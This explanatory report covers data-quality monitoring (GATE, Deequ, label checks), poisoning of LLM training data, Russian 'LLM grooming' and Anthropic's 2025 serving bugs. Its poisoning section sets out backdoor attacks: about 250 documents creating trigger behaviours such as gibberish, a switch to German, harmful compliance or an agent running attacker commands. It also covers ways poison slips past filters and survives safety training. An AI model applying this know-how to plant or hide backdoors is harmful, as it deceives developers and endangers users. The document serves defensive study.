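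Meta's engineers started with a simple completeness check. It alerted the engineer on call if the share of non-missing values for a feature dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts. Some spent months adjusting the thresholds, and eventually they abandoned the method.

Monitoring each feature separately produces many unhelpful alarms, largely because there are so many features. A common rule raises an alarm when today's value is more than three standard deviations from the average of the past week. If the values follow a bell curve, this happens by chance about 0.27% of the time, so 20,000 features would produce about 54 false alarms a day. Many features also move together, so a single harmless event, such as a holiday, can set off hundreds of alarms. And a feature can be badly corrupted without affecting predictions if the model hardly uses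 it.

The researchers therefore built a method called GATE, which uses about a month of past data to sort related features into groups. For each feature, it calculates six statistics, including the share of non-missing values, the mean and the number of distinct values, and measures how unusual each statistic is compared with the past week. It then averages these measures within each group and compares the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days. It raises an alarm only if the day looks very different even from those days. This means a Saturday is mostly compared with other quiet days, and one odd feature in a large group has little effect.

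Shankar and colleagues tested GATE and several other methods on two Instagram pipelines, each with more than 20,000 features and about a month of data from the summer of 2022. They counted a day as bad if predictions got noticeably worse or clicks fell sharply. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the bad days, then compared what share of each method's alarms fell on bad days. On average, the best method's share was 2.1 times that of an earlier technique. It was 2.9 times as high in the pipeline with fewer failures and 1.3 times as high in the other.

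A ratio doesn't show how many false alarms would remain, since a doubling in the share of alarms that are correct could be a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. The test was also small. In the first pipeline, 17% to 33% of days were bad, or roughly five to ten days, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count. In the second, up to 59% were bad, so a check that raised an alarm every day would have been right up to 59% of the time. The researchers also set the thresholds knowing which days had been bad, and an operator choosing a threshold in advance would probably do worse. The study is better evidence that grouping features reduces false alarms than it is of how many faults GATE would catch in a live service.

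GATE also helped engineers diagnose a drop in one model's performance. Nobody had found the cause after several days, because most of the model's more than 10,000 features looked odd in some way. The group that GATE ranked as most unusual contained many audio-related features, which led the engineers to a sound bug.

The Deequ paper contains no comparable test. Schelter and colleagues measured how fast the tool ran on up to 120 million product records, and checked whether the rules it generated from a sample held for the rest of the data. On a set of Twitter profiles, most of the rules held, but one that listed the permitted languages left out rare ones such as Turkish and Hungarian, and would have rejected valid users if applied strictly. Amazon's teams used the tool to stop suspicious data from being published, but the paper doesn't report how often they were right to do so.

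Dong, Palpanas and Sahri (2025) made a more recent comparison in *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework*. They tested several tools on 50 clean and 50 faulty batches from each of several public data sets. They planted the faults themselves in the hotel bookings and credit card applications data. For missing values, typing errors and out-of-range numbers, they altered 20% of the values in three columns. Deequ with automatically generated rules caught every faulty batch, but its accuracy of 53% to 55% means it also flagged at least 90% of the clean ones. With hand-tuned rules, Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) made almost no mistakes on these faults.

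Both tools missed every batch with records whose values were plausible separately but contradicted each other, such as an applicant employed for longer than she had been alive. The researchers' own tool, DQuaG, caught all of these batches. It trains a neural network on clean records to learn how the columns relate, then flags a batch if too many of its records don't fit the pattern.

This result is less damaging to Deequ than it looks. Deequ has a built-in rule that one column must always be less than another, which is what the employment example requires. Dong and colleagues tuned the competing tools themselves and evidently didn't include that rule. They showed that a rule-based check misses a contradiction nobody has thought of, a limitation that comes as much from the people writing the rules as from the software.

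In the same study, GATE flagged every batch from two real-world datasets, including the clean ones. The comparison may have been unfair, because GATE looks for changes over time and the batches were random samples. The tests may also have been too easy for DQuaG, since half of the batches were faulty and the planted errors were large. DQuaG's accuracy fell to between 83% and 86% on batches of only ten records, and its designers acknowledge that it may miss a single bad record among a few thousand.

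### Wrong values that look right

Schelter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy. If a red product has "XL" in its colour field, a list of permitted colours will catch the error. The list will not catch "blue", which is a permitted colour but wrong for this product. Catching that error requires comparing the value with the product or with other information about it. Deequ can look for such errors by training a small model to predict one field from others. In a test on fashion products, such a model predicted the brand from the name and description almost perfectly, but few fields are that predictable.

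The lender's misplaced decimal point is this kind of error, since a debt of £200,000 is ordinary for someone with a mortgage. If the import program drops the decimal point from every record, the average debt rises a hundredfold, and a comparison with earlier batches will easily catch the error. If it drops the point from one record in ten thousand, the average rises by only about 1%. That could pass for normal variation, and the lender may find out only when an applicant complains.

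Such errors can be very common when software extracts the data from text. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects measurements of materials from scientific papers. An early audit of seven records that had reached the trusted set found two defective. One labelled a coefficient as a different physical property, and in the other the software had misread a unit of electric field as a temperature. Two months later, with a much better extractor, about half of the values still differed from a hand-read standard in at least one field. When the software also read images of the pages, it found 43% of the standard's values, up from 37%, but the share of its output that was correct fell from 46% to 38%. A completeness check alone would have shown this as an improvement.

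Wrong labels cause a different kind of harm, because a model learns from them as correct answers. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) applied automated rules to labelled sensor data that people had already inspected. The rules found 35,931 errors, affecting 2.18% of the labels and their attributes. Reviewers checked every alarm. All the alarms were real for six types of error, and 96% or 97% were real for three more. A rule that flags objects labelled as above the horizon was more prone to false alarms because it assumes flat ground.

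These results are much better than those Meta's engineers got from their completeness alerts, partly because the rules test for things that are nearly always errors. But the rules check only the label files, not the sensor data. If someone labels a lorry as a car and gives the box a believable size and position, the rules won't catch the mistake. The 2.18% is therefore a minimum. An attacker can also get past the rules by choosing false labels that look normal.

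To estimate how many plausible errors remain, someone has to compare a random sample of the data with the original source. Without people who read the papers independently of the software, the materials researchers would not know that half of their values are wrong. But human inspection cannot replace the rules, because inspectors of the sensor data missed nearly 36,000 errors that a program could find.

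## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

An attacker who plants documents in a training set can give them the right format, a normal length and fluent wording, so ordinary data checks will pass them. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are especially vulnerable because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers studying these attacks usually try to create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

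Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share hardly matters. About 250 documents were enough to poison every model they trained, regardless of the amount of clean training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

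### Seventy-two models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the data sets ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the smallest data set overall had 6 billion tokens.

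The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions. This made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each to see how much the results varied by chance.

The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

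The team also tested a subtler backdoor than gibberish, one that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers train a model on example questions and answers. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The simplest equation that fitted the results gives the attack success rate as

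0.86 · n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. By this equation, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. In another test, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor from 50 to 90 examples whether the data set had 1,000 entries or 100,000.

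### Why a fixed count matters

The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The table compares an attacker who needs 0.1% of the training data with one who needs 250 such documents. The last row is an extrapolation because nobody has tested the fixed count at that scale.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
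| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | 0.0000042% |

A large volume of training data protects a model if the attacker must poison a percentage of it, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, more data makes the same 250 easier to hide. Inspection by hand also becomes impractical, because a random sample of 10,000 from a billion training documents would include one of the 250 only about once in 400 tries.

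The fixed count applies to backdoors, not to every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to corrupt a substantial share of its data. Backdoors probably differ because a rare trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model never learns from clean text to respond to it differently.

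### What the experiment left out

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and they acknowledge that more complex ones may need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that can act on a computer, run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and none of the data used afterwards. The largest model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% with the other. The rates for a single attempt are lower for both triggers.

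In that study, 0.1% of the training data was 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much poison as in the 250-document experiment. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. But every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell from the results whether the amount of poison or its share of the data mattered. The largest model also had only 4 billion parameters.

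The original experiment is also limited by model size, since its largest model had 13 billion parameters, well below the largest commercial models. The same 250 documents worked across a twentyfold range of sizes, so it is reasonable to expect the pattern to continue in somewhat larger models, but the experiment did not test frontier models.

The experiment's most important omission is the data pipeline. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training set. A real attacker has to publish them, wait for a crawler (a program that copies web pages) to find them, and hope they pass the developer's filters. The attacker might therefore have to publish far more than 250 documents.

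### Source records and file hashes

A source record contains a document's origin and the date the developer downloaded it. If a site turns out to be malicious, the developer can use these records to remove everything that came from it and identify the models trained on that material, but the records don't show whether a document is trustworthy.

Hashes detect content that has changed since someone approved it. Many image data sets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular data sets.

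They recommended that the list's maintainer publish a hash of each image as it was when listed, so that the download program can discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the ten data sets they studied adopted this. The hashes only help if the download program checks them. Two older data sets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

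Checking images against their original hashes fully protects against this attack, but it discards much of the data set. Carlini and colleagues had most of the original files from a 2018 set of 3.3 million images. When they downloaded the set again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Nearly all of these were probably false alarms, because an image fails if its owner has resized it or saved it in another format, and the researchers knew of no real poisoning of such data sets. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

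Waiting before adding new edits to training data helps where moderators are already removing bad ones. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make an edit minutes before the copy and have it preserved even if a moderator soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of such edits caught from 50% to 90%.

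None of this works for Common Crawl, the vast public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their training text. Its pages have no trusted originals to compare them with, and no moderator reviews them.

### What a filter can remove

Suppose a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, each independently of the others. For 250 to survive on average, the attacker has to plant 25,000. If the filter also removes 1% of good documents, a corpus of a billion documents loses about 10 million good ones, or about 400 for every poisoned document removed.

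Filtering out 1% of a huge corpus may do little harm to the model overall, but the losses are unlikely to be random. A filter that flags unusual text could remove much of the existing text in a dialect or a small language while removing very little English news.

The figure of 25,000 depends on the assumption of independence, which fails in several ways:

- If the documents share a template, the filter may recognise all of them or none. With a 99% chance of recognising the template, 25,000 documents would leave no survivors 99 times in 100 and 25,000 survivors the other time. The average is still 250, but planting more doesn't improve the attacker's odds.
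- If they all sit on one website, a single blocklist entry removes the lot.
- If the attacker can run the same filter at home, the attacker can publish only documents that pass. Nearly all of them will then survive, and the number to plant falls back towards 250.

The same problem affects a second filter. Two independent filters that each remove 99% of poisoned documents would force the attacker to plant 2.5 million to get 250 through, but if both look for the same clues, the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

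In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted comments get through the openly published pipeline behind the Dolma 3 data set. They simulated the comments in saved copies of web pages, so no live site was affected. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had a comment section. The text-extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, the estimated share of pages from which a planted comment would reach the data set.

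At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages for 250 to survive. Most of those pages don't accept comments. Extraction and filtering remove about 96% of the comments that are posted, so about 6,300 posted comments would be enough if crawlers visited all the pages. The 99% assumed in the worked example therefore slightly favors the defender.

The filters also barely distinguished poison from genuine comments. They removed 94.5% of pages with planted comments and 92.8% of pages with genuine ones, so their false-alarm rate was almost as high as their detection rate. They removed the poison mainly because web comments are poor training text.

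Removing duplicates made no difference to whether the planted comments survived, because the tool compared whole documents, and two pages that share the same comment are still mostly different. A tool that compared passages might do better against repeated text, though not against an attacker who varies the wording.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the less natural kinds of poison, including text meant to make a model produce gibberish, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning. Rewriting could therefore defeat the kind of attack in the 250-document experiment while letting misinformation through. Graf and colleagues also propose treating comments separately from the main text and flagging pages that accept posts without a login, but didn't test either.

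### Training a backdoor away

Later training on clean data weakens backdoors by varying amounts. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In the Llama fine-tuning test, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

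Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. But this was a favourable test, because the researchers knew the backdoor's effect and trained the model to do the opposite. Ordinary safety training might similarly counter a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since it teaches models to refuse them. It is less likely to counter an effect that the designers of the training never considered.

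Later clean training may not remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues put their models with the agent backdoor through three later stages of clean training, including training on safety preferences. The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% at the end. Larger models kept the backdoor better than smaller ones.

Graf and colleagues found the reverse with poison that favoured one brand over another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, their largest pretrained model preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean one did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to under 3 points, and larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. One possible explanation is that a brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so general training can change it, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the clean data include its trigger.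 The studies also used different models and training methods, so a developer can't assume either result will apply to its own model.

### Testing a finished model

Ordinary performance tests are almost useless for finding a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia came within one percentage point of the clean version's accuracy on seven standard tests. Hu and colleagues also found no loss of general ability, and their models almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger.

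Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion phrases. Specialised tests therefore look for indirect signs. Some search inputs for improbable words, some try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's internal activity, and others compare the model with examples known to be clean or poisoned. Souly and colleagues review these methods without giving detection rates, and note that searching for improbable words raises false alarms because real text contains many of them.

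### Medical misinformation

Another option is to screen the model's answers. Alber and colleagues tried this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they replaced or supplemented part of a training set so that 0.001% of it was medical misinformation. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

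Their screen used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The review reports that the screen had a detection rate of 91.9%, that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful, and that its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. A detection rate of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7% imply that 80.3% of flagged answers were harmful, not 81.3%, so one digit is probably a misprint.

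The larger uncertainty is how the screen would perform on everyday questions. If, for illustration, half of the test answers were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the good ones. At that rate, in a service where 1 answer in 100 is harmful, only about 4% of the screen's alarms would be real. The screen could still be worth using if a false alarm only prompts a second check, but not if it blocks the answer.

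Unlike filtering the training data, a screen of this kind can catch a falsehood regardless of how it got into the answer. But it only works in a field where somebody maintains a reliable list of facts and updates it as new treatments appear.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Disinformation researchers at the American Sunlight Project argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may be aimed at AI models,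 a tactic they call "LLM grooming". One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Such low traffic is consistent with their theory, but it could also mean that the site failed to attract readers.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false stories spread by the network, repeated them about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8% (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025).

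The two rates measure different things. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had spread, and it tested more chatbots. Each of the 13 or 15 topics accounts for 7% or 8% of the prompts, so a different choice of topics could change either result considerably. Neither rate describes how chatbots answer ordinary questions about the news, most of which don't involve these stories.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found mainly to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. A data void therefore suggests that the page reached the chatbot through a search and not through training. It doesn't rule out manipulation, because hostile states may target such gaps deliberately, as Maristany de las Casas (2025) points out in *Talking points*.

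The audits can't settle this because they examined only the answers. A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its model learned the claim in training, or because its search tool retrieved a bad page when the user asked. NewsGuard's stories ran up to February 2025, a month before its report. Models take months to train and release, so the chatbots probably found the latest stories by searching. For older stories, an operator could turn off the search tool and ask again. If the false claim disappears, retrieval was the likely cause. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training, though possibly from a source other than the Pravda sites.

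The 250-document result doesn't settle the matter either, because no other training data counteracts a backdoor's trigger, whereas a great deal of accurate reporting covers the same events as the network's articles. This difference matters even though 3,600 of the network's 2024 articles, well over 250, would remain if filters removed 99.9% of them. Graf and colleagues' brand experiment is a closer comparison, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect in that experiment.

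An operator can fix a retrieval problem within minutes by blocking the sites from its search tool. Correcting a claim in the model's weights requires further training, or screening the answers until a new model is ready. Developers can also keep the sites out of the next training set. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects. The site list is precise but misses new addresses until someone adds them. The topic filter can catch pages from unknown sites, but it also removes independent Russian writing on the same subjects.

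## Faults in serving a model: Claude in August and September 2025

A model trained on clean data can still give bad answers if the servers that run it have a fault. In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes all three to infrastructure bugs and says the company never lowers quality to cope with demand.

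Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and API (the interface other programs use to send requests), or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a fault can affect some servers but not others.

### Three bugs at once

| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Compiler fault |
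|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (to 28 August), Sonnet 4 (to 2 September) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Repair | Fix released from 4 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

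The first bug involved servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version of Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens at once. On 5 August, the routing software began sending some ordinary short requests to these servers, and the answers got worse. The report doesn't explain why the long-text configuration harmed short requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share of requests misrouted reached 16% during one hour on 31 August.

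About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during this period. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

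Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, listed this bug as resolved on 9 September. According to the later report, the fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

The second bug came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the context. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or code might have an obvious syntax error. After reversing the change, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, though this test won't catch a wrong word in the right language.

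The third bug was in the step that chooses each token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The serving software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, such as 99%, and picks one of them at random. Anthropic spreads each model over many TPU chips, so finding the most probable tokens means sorting probabilities stored on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

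In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to run faster. Two steps could then disagree on which token was most probable, causing the software to drop it. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault in the compiler. Without the workaround, the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

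This fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers first saw it in Haiku 3.5. After later complaints from users, they reversed the change on Opus 3 as well. They also reversed it on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never managed to reproduce the fault there. They then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use. An improvement had exposed a previously unknown fault, as also happened at Cloudflare two months later.

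### Why the evaluations missed them

Cloudflare's automated test detected a problem within three minutes of the first errors. Anthropic took 30 days to release a fix for the routing bug, because a server with this kind of fault still returns an answer, often a good one.

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on a small "canary" group first. Anthropic says these checks failed partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. If one bad token appears halfway through a calculation and the model then corrects itself, a benchmark that marks only the final answer records a success, even though a user reading the whole reply would see the mistake.

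Where the tests ran also mattered, because a benchmark sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending other people's requests to a different one. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the routing bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

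Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't simply collect the bad answers and look for a pattern. The company plans to build better tools for investigating the reports that users send. But some diagnosis doesn't require reading conversations. An operator can record each request's length and the type of server that handled it without keeping the text. A daily count of short requests on long-text servers could have revealed the routing bug in its first week.

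### One set of weights, different answers

Operators cannot easily spot a faulty server by comparing its answers with those of a healthy one, because two healthy servers also give different answers. Random sampling causes some of this variation. Operators can remove it by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but in practice the answers still vary.

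In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab reports asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If a chip adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back to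 1.

A busy server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects how its software divides up the additions. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Chip type and the number of chips also affect the order of the additions, and a compiler can change the precision, as it did in Anthropic's case. Some models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in these models, other users' requests can also affect which sub-networks a token goes to.

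Most of these differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. Once one word changes, everything after it can change too.

One study ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working, accuracy on the 30 AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, equivalent to fewer than three problems. On a 500-question set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating in 32 bits almost eliminated the variation on both sets.

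A model's individual answers can change while its average accuracy hardly moves. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a Llama model on about 25,000 questions, then repeated the test with the same setup, with different serving software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points. An operator that treated every changed answer as a fault would have too many alarms to investigate.

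### How many trials it takes to see a small drop

Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose that a healthy server gets 80% of test questions right and that a misrouted request has only a 70% chance. If 16% of requests go astray, the average falls by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points, to 78.4%. The number of trials needed on each version, before and after the fault, is approximately

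n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, which statisticians call the test's power. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.784, n is about 10,100.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many trials. During the first weeks of the routing bug, when it affected 0.8% of requests, the average would have fallen by 0.08 points. Detecting that drop would take 3.9 million trials per version, more than anyone would run.

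Testing each server group separately avoids diluting the fault with results from unaffected servers. On the affected servers alone, success falls from 80% to 70%, and 291 trials per group are enough to detect the drop, whether those servers handle 16% of the traffic or 0.8%.

Asking both versions the same questions helps as well. The test that Kübler and colleagues recommend ignores every question on which the two versions get the same result, and checks whether the flips go mostly from right to wrong. The number of questions needed is then

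N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of questions that flip) / (drop in accuracy)².

If 2.8% flip harmlessly, and the fault turns another 1.6% from right to wrong, N is about 1,350.

| What the operator tests | Drop in success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |
| All traffic, 16% affected | 1.6 points | 10,100 |
| The same, with identical questions | 1.6 points | 1,350 |
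| The affected server group alone | 10 points | 291 |
| The same, with identical questions | 10 points | 100 |

The figures for identical questions assume a temperature of zero. In one of Kübler and colleagues' experiments, a modest amount of random sampling flipped about 20% of the results. With that many flips, the number of questions needed rises from 1,350 to about 6,100, and most of the advantage is gone.

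Testing many groups also means more false alarms. An operator that tests 20 groups every day at the 5% level will get about one false alarm a day. At the 0.1% level, it would get about one every 50 days, but each group would need about 630 trials instead of 291. The 20 groups would then need about 12,600 trials per round, still fewer than the 22,000 that a test of all traffic would need at the same level.

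Some test questions can be left out. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with a little randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed more than 40% of the questions but kept at least 85% of the flips between right and wrong answers that appeared when they later compressed the model. In their main experiments, the method flagged a drop as small as 0.3 points and none of the harmless changes. The 0.3-point result is fairly weak evidence, though, because a drop that large had about a 2.5% chance of appearing by luck, and the team made more than a dozen comparisons.

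### Testing live servers

The simplest check is to send a fixed set of reference prompts to every server group and score the answers. The prompts have to resemble real traffic. An operator that tested its long-text servers only with long documents would have missed the routing bug, because those servers had trouble with short requests. The operator should also send some prompts through the public endpoint that customers use and record which server replied, so that the check covers the router too.

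Comparing output probabilities gives more information per request. The operator feeds the same text to a TPU and a GPU and compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. Healthy servers show how much difference to expect from rounding, and anything well outside that range needs investigating. This method would have suited the corrupted-output bug, which gave high probabilities to unlikely tokens. It could easily have missed the compiler fault, which occurred after the model had calculated its probabilities. To catch that fault, the operator would also have to check the selected tokens, preferably without extra debugging code, which could make the fault disappear.

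A staged release, like those at Cloudflare, helps only if the first small group produces enough evidence. If a service handles 100,000 requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version, that version takes about ten hours to handle 10,100. Even then, the operator doesn't know which ordinary requests were answered correctly, so it still needs test questions it can mark. The routing bug also got worse more than three weeks after it began, because of a separate traffic change. A trial of the original change would have ended by then.

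Continuous evaluation of live servers covers that gap because it doesn't require the operator to know that something has changed. By testing each group of servers daily, an operator could reasonably hope to find a ten-point drop within a few days. Anthropic announced such testing in September 2025, along with evaluations designed to distinguish working from broken servers, but hasn't published detection or false-alarm rates for either.

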